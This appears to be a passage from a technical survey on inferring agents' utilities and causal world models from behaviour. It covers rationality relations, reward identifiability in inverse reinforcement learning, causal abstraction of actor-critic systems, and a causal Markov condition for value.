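The simulations that recovered causal structure from imperfect agents with a known utility rest on a theorem from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models*. For almost all diagrams of the kind they consider, an agent's best decisions under a large enough set of interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. These can be recovered by finding the interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent gets 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden coin has landed, and knows that the experimenter will turn it to tails with probability $r$. If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the agent guesses heads as long as $(1-r)\theta > 1/2$. A switch at $r = 0.375$ therefore implies that $\theta = 0.8$. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the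 best, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the decision affects the utility only directly, which excludes the runner, whose training works through her fitness. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, outlines a planned doctoral thesis on finding algorithms efficient enough for larger problems and recovering an imperfect agent's beliefs about causes, even where they are wrong.

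## Utility as a function of variables rather than a node in the graph

Every test so far is meant to find utilities among the nodes of a graph. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond argue that utilities shouldn't be nodes, and define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph instead. They reason that an arrow into a node represents a cause, but if someone simply wants there to be more bicycles in the world, her utility consists of the number of bicycles rather than being caused by it.

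Their example has a second person, who wants fewer bicycles. Let $B$ be the number of bicycles. With utility nodes, the graph is $U_1 \leftarrow B \to U_2$, where $U_1 = B$ and $U_2 = -B$. In a causal model, one should be able to change how $U_1$ depends on $B$ without changing how $U_2$ does. But nobody can make $U_1$ equal 100 and $U_2$ equal $-50$, because there would have to be both 100 bicycles and 50 bicycles. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing logically independent variables, which also rules out this pair of nodes.

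Leaving both nodes out causes a different problem. Suppose the graph contains only $B$ and one decision for each person, $D_1 \to B \leftarrow D_2$. Both decision rules respond to the mechanism of $B$, and both arrows are terminal. Algorithm 2 then labels $B$ a utility and gives all three variables the same colour, as if the two opponents were one agent. The label correctly shows that both people care about $B$, but it doesn't show that they want opposite things.

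The objection applies only to utility nodes that rename another variable. In the mouse example, $U$ records whether the mouse finds the cheese, which is an event in the maze, and an experimenter can move the cheese to change how that event comes about. Jørgensen and colleagues use a utility node themselves in a simulation of countries that vote on pollution, where they need one because the experiment changes the citizens' preferences, for example through a tax.

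### Rationality relations

A utility function $\mathcal{U}$ assigns a number to every combination of values of the object-level variables. The two people in the example have $\mathcal{U}_1 = b$ and $\mathcal{U}_2 = -b$. A runner who values fitness and the prize equally has $\mathcal{U} = x + u$, so the modeller no longer needs to add a node that copies her fitness.

Determining whether a decision $D$ pursues a given utility requires comparing its decision rule with the rules that would be rational under that utility. Let $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$ be a setting of all the mechanisms except $\tilde D$, and let $F(\tilde{\mathbf{c}})$ be the resulting decision rule. A rationality relation $\mathcal{R}$ specifies, for each $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$, the rules that an agent with this utility could rationally adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues call $\tilde D$ an $(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U})$-agent if $F(\tilde{\mathbf{c}})$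 is one of these rules for every $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$.

Their main example is the best response relation, which lists the rules with the highest expected utility:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{BR}}(\tilde{\mathbf{c}}) = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \tilde{\mathbf{c}}}[\mathcal{U}(\mathbf{V})].$$

For a mouse that wants cheese, the list contains only "go right" when $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is positive, only "go left" when it is negative, and every rule when it is zero. A mouse that always goes right does the best it can in the original maze, but it isn't a cheese-maximising agent because it still goes right after the experimenter moves the cheese.

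The choice of relation can determine whether a utility shows up in behaviour. Ann wants Ben to visit for her cake, but once his rule is fixed, all her rules are best responses, so her behaviour doesn't reveal this. Jørgensen and colleagues also define first-mover rationality, under which an agent assumes that the others will adapt to its choice. Under that relation, at least if Ann's only two rules are to always bake or never bake, she always bakes if she wants company and never bakes if she would rather be alone, so her baking would reveal what she values. But the experimenter must know what Ann believes about Ben's wishes, and Ann must still expect him to adapt after the experimenter has fixed his rule.

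### Constant and equivalent utilities

If $\mathcal{U}$ is constant, every rule is a best response, so every variable counts as an agent that maximises it, including the rock in the water pipe. As Jørgensen and colleagues say, describing the rock this way leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either.

They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if, given the same observations, it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but the condition as written restricts the agent's behaviour and not its utility. The recommender system's click predictor changes when users react to posts in a new way, so it still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility.

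Kenton and colleagues' assumption about ties is more useful here. An agent with a constant utility is always indifferent, so if she breaks ties by a fixed order, she never changes her rule. Any change then shows that her utility isn't constant, which no behaviour could show without an assumption of this kind.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, have studied such ambiguities in detail. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently, except in environments with one state and two actions. The proof is that there are uncountably many ways to rank the policies but only finitely many sets of optimal actions, so some different rankings must share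 a set.

For instance, suppose a diner values fish at 1 and soup at 0. She orders the fish whether she values salad at 0.5 or 0.9. She would prefer salad to a coin toss between fish and soup only in the second case, but her order doesn't show which case is true.

Some ambiguities disappear when the environment changes. One can often move reward from the result of an action to the action itself without changing the expected reward, which is an example of what Skalse and Abate call S'-redistribution. Compare a runner who values fitness with one who doesn't care about fitness but gets 0.8 from the act of training and 0.3 from resting:

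| What she values | Original plan (train, rest) | Harsh plan (train, rest) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.80 | trains, then rests |
| The act of training | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.30 | trains under both |

Under the original plan, the two runners get the same expected utility from every policy. They come apart only when the training plan changes.

Potential shaping is harder to detect. It adds a reward for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

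$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a runner who wants only the prize also gets 0.5 when she becomes fit and loses 0.5 when the season ends. Without discounting, the two amounts cancel, so they give her no extra reason to train. Making the prize a lottery doesn't change this, because fitness still adds nothing to her total.

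*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies in each task. It also cites earlier work in which data from several tasks reduced the ambiguity about the reward. A mechanism intervention has a similar effect, since it gives the agent a new task. No new task can reveal potential shaping, but the runner's two extra rewards cancel, so her utility function $u + 0.5x - 0.5x$ is just $u$. The difference exists only if the modeller draws the extra rewards as separate utility nodes.

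### Three graphs of the actor-critic system

The variables of the actor-critic system are the critic's predictions ($Q$), the actor's action ($A$), the state ($S$), the reward ($R$), the prediction for the chosen action ($Y$) and the critic's accuracy ($W$). There are three candidate graphs:

| Graph | Arrows | Decisions | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | $A \to S \to R \to W$, $\;A \to Y \leftarrow Q$, $\;Y \to W$ | $A$ and $Q$ | $Y$ for the actor, $W$ for the critic |
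| Critic only | the same | $Q$ | $W$ |
| Coarse | $A \to S \to R$ | $A$ | $R$ |

The child-cutting test gives the first graph. Christiano's objection relies on the second, which is misleading because it treats $A$ as a chance variable even though the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule. This response is an arrow between mechanisms, $\tilde Q \to \tilde A$, which an ordinary influence diagram leaves out.

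In the coarse graph, the state and the reward both lie on the path from the decision to the utility, so the criteria imply, as expected, that the system has an incentive to control both. Kenton and colleagues described this graph as accurate but less detailed. They did not argue why one may use it, and Jørgensen and colleagues set out to provide that argument.

Suppose there are two actions and two states, each numbered 0 and 1. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward of 1 in each state, and let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1. The expected reward of action $a$ is then

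$$\rho_a = (1 - s_a)\, r_0 + s_a\, r_1.$$

In their model, the critic predicts $Q = (\rho_0, \rho_1)$, and the actor chooses action 1 if $Q(0) \le Q(1)$ and action 0 otherwise. Substituting the first rule into the second, the actor chooses action 1 exactly when $\rho_0 \le \rho_1$. A single agent that maximised the reward directly could follow the same rule. With invented numbers:

| | $r_0, r_1$ | $s_0, s_1$ | Critic's predictions | Action |
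|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0 |
| Action 0 leads to state 1 less often | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| The reward moves to state 0 | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6 | 1 |

### When the coarse graph is valid

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues extend it to models with mechanism variables. The modeller has to specify

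- which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for
- a translation $\tau$ of their values
- a translation $\omega$ of interventions on their mechanisms.

The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, for every detailed intervention $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$P_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}}(\tau(\mathbf{V})) = P^*_{\omega(\tilde{\mathbf{y}})}(\mathbf{V}^*),$$

where the stars mark the coarse model. In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. If a model has several equilibria, the two sets of distributions have to match.

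The action, state and reward in the actor-critic system translate to themselves, and the other variables have no counterpart. The substitution above works for any $r_0$, $r_1$, $s_0$ and $s_1$, so the condition holds. The reward is therefore a utility of the whole system, although neither the actor nor the critic maximises it.

But this result holds only for interventions that $\omega$ covers, and those don't include changes to the critic. Suppose an engineer makes the critic always predict 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. The actor will then choose action 1 even if only action 0 is ever rewarded, whereas the coarse model predicts action 0.

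The result also depends on the critic making correct predictions about actions that the actor never takes, which best response doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true expected rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, and the critic predicts 0.2 and 0.1. The actor chooses action 0, and the critic's prediction for that action is right. Neither can do better by changing its rule alone, so both are playing best responses, yet the system gets half the reward it could. The model excludes this equilibrium by stipulating that both predictions are correct. In practice, an actor that sometimes tried the other action would give the critic a reason to correct its mistake. (This example isn't from the paper.)

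Two agents with the same utility may also fail to form one agent. In an example from the paper, two players each choose 0 or 1 and share a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both, so a model with one best-responding agent isn't a valid abstraction. It would be valid if both players had first-mover rationality and correct beliefs about each other. Algorithm 2 gives such a pair the same colour whether or not the abstraction is valid.

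Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a non-trivial agent can't emerge from parts that never respond to other mechanisms, provided that the simplification loses no information about what the agent observes. Without that condition, a part that follows a fixed rule can seem to adapt. For example, if a lamp comes on when it rains and the simplified model merges rain and snow into "bad weather", a shift from snow to rain will make the lamp come on more often in bad weather.

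The voting simulation measures how well one utility function can represent many people. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country votes on its pollution level. A neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in each country's utility function. The updated functions then predict the new pollution levels.

| Voting method | Reduction in prediction error |
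|---|---|
| The level with the highest total utility for the citizens | 95.0% |
| The median vote | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

With a random dictator, the country's utility function predicted pollution levels less accurately than a baseline that always predicts the levels from before the change. Even where the prediction works, it doesn't fully determine the utility function. Each country's utility has three coefficients, and the equilibrium depends only on their ratios, so doubling all three leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

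### A causal Markov condition for value

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) also defines utility as a function of the variables in a causal graph, but he asks people about their utilities instead of inferring them from behaviour. He aims to use causal knowledge to break a complicated utility function into small parts.

He defines the conditional value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is already the case:

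$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y).$$

For a runner who values fitness and the prize equally, being fit and winning is worth 2 and just winning is worth 1, so fitness adds 1. For a runner who wants only the prize, both are worth 1, so fitness adds nothing.

The ordinary causal Markov condition concerns probabilities. Given a variable's parents, the variable is independent of everything else it doesn't affect. Vassend's condition reverses the arrows. Given a variable's children, its value is independent of everything else that isn't one of its ancestors:

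$$u(x \mid \mathrm{ch}_X, \mathbf{n}) = u(x \mid \mathrm{ch}_X),$$

where $\mathrm{ch}_X$ gives the values of the children and $\mathbf{n}$ the values of any such non-ancestors.

In Vassend's main example, a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic ($A$), which affects symptom relief ($S$) and the chance of an adverse reaction ($E$). Both affect the length of the hospital stay ($T$) and the patient's welfare ($W$), and the stay also affects welfare. Some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. Once we know whether the patient had relief and whether she had a reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given the antibiotic. If the graph left out the reaction, the risk factor would still matter. Vassend therefore requires the graph to include every shared effect of its variables.

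The condition concerns what a person's utilities should be, given her causal beliefs. Vassend derives it partly from causal decision theory, according to which an intervention's value depends only on its effects. Someone who violates the condition may simply value things differently, or the graph may be missing a shared effect.

If the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

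$$u(A, S, E, T, W) = u(W) + u(T \mid W) + u(S \mid T, W) + u(E \mid T, W) + u(A \mid S, E).$$

Vassend uses this sum in two algorithms, one for eliciting utilities and one for turning them into an influence diagram. Together they work like this:

1. Start with the variables that have no children, and ask what each of their values is worth.
2. Work backwards through the graph. For each variable, ask what it adds given each combination of its children's values.
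3. Put the answers on a common scale, for instance by asking the person to choose between lotteries.
4. For every variable whose term isn't zero, create a value node, and draw arrows into it from the variable and its children.

A full table over eight binary variables, including the risk factor, would need 256 entries, while there are at most 64 local questions.

In the antibiotic example, $S$, $E$, $T$ and $W$ get value nodes. The antibiotic gets none if it matters only through its effects. Vassend gives it a small value of its own in a later numerical version, so it would get a value node there too. In that version, high welfare is worth 100, symptom relief is worth 10, and the antibiotic adds 5 if the patient has relief and no reaction. With a short stay, the total is 115.

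This rule separates means from ends much as the child-cutting test does, except that Vassend holds the children fixed and asks whether the variable still adds value. His method starts from stated utilities, so it can't be used to study a mouse. He suggests that his condition could also narrow down the reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, but he doesn't develop the idea.

Even with people, the questions need careful wording. Vassend lists Richard Jeffrey's decision theory among the frameworks his approach covers. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a fact is an average over the ways it could be true. With the earlier numbers, a runner who has trained is fit with probability 0.96 if she wins and 0.64 if she loses. If she values only fitness, the theory still values winning above losing, so the prize would get a value node although she doesn't care about it. The analyst has to ask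 what winning is worth to her apart from what it indicates about her fitness.

Vassend also allows utilities to change with the graph. If the organisers make the prize a lottery, fitness no longer affects the prize and so loses a child in the graph. The analyst should then reassess the value of fitness. The child-cutting test assumes that this value stays the same, so it can't distinguish a runner who began to enjoy being fit only after the change from one who had valued fitness all along.

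### Which variables the function depends on

Jørgensen and colleagues interpret the 2022 correctness theorem as identifying which variables enter an agent's utility function. A variable enters the function if changing it alone can change the utility. Identifying these variables differs from identifying utility nodes, because the variables need not contribute separate amounts that add up.

Suppose a woman orders a hat while her sister knits her a coat. Each can be red or blue, and the woman only wants them to match. She orders a red hat if the coat will probably be red. If she hears that her sister has switched to blue wool, she orders blue, and if she hears that the shop always sends the wrong colour, she orders the colour she doesn't want. In a model whose only variables are her order, the hat's colour and the coat's colour, neither garment's colour has children, so the child-cutting test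 labels both as utilities.

We can't explain her choices as the sum of a value for the hat and a value for the coat, because her preference between hats would then be the same regardless of the coat. A function that equals 1 when the colours match and 0 otherwise does explain them. A modeller could add a node for whether the colours match, but the two colours logically determine its value, so nobody could change its mechanism. The bicycle example has the same problem.

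Finding the shape of the utility function takes more than finding its variables. Suppose someone prefers two bicycles to one and one to none. If each of her options leads to a definite number of bicycles, her choices reveal only that order. To learn more, the experimenter can offer her a choice between one bicycle for certain and a gamble that gives two with probability $r$ and otherwise none. If she switches to the gamble at $r = 0.7$, one bicycle is worth 0.7 on a scale where none is worth 0 and two are worth 1. The theorem's assumptions guarantee only deterministic settings, which are enough to determine the labels but not the function's shape. Even with gambles, the zero point and unit of the scale remain arbitrary.

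The agent's causal beliefs also matter. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) keeps a special variable for utility but treats it as a function of the causal model and its background conditions. It reports a 2024 result by Halpern and Piermont that if a person's preferences between interventions meet certain conditions, a utility function over the variables and a set of causal beliefs together explain those preferences.

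An example from Halpern and colleagues shows why one needs both. The Aitions, an imaginary tribe, get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual because they believe the sun won't rise without it. In the true causal graph, the ritual has no effect on the sun. An experimenter who used that graph would find that the ritual has no children to cut off, and would label it a utility. To find out whether the Aitions value the ritual for its own sake, she would have to convince them that the sun will rise anyway and see whether they still perform it.
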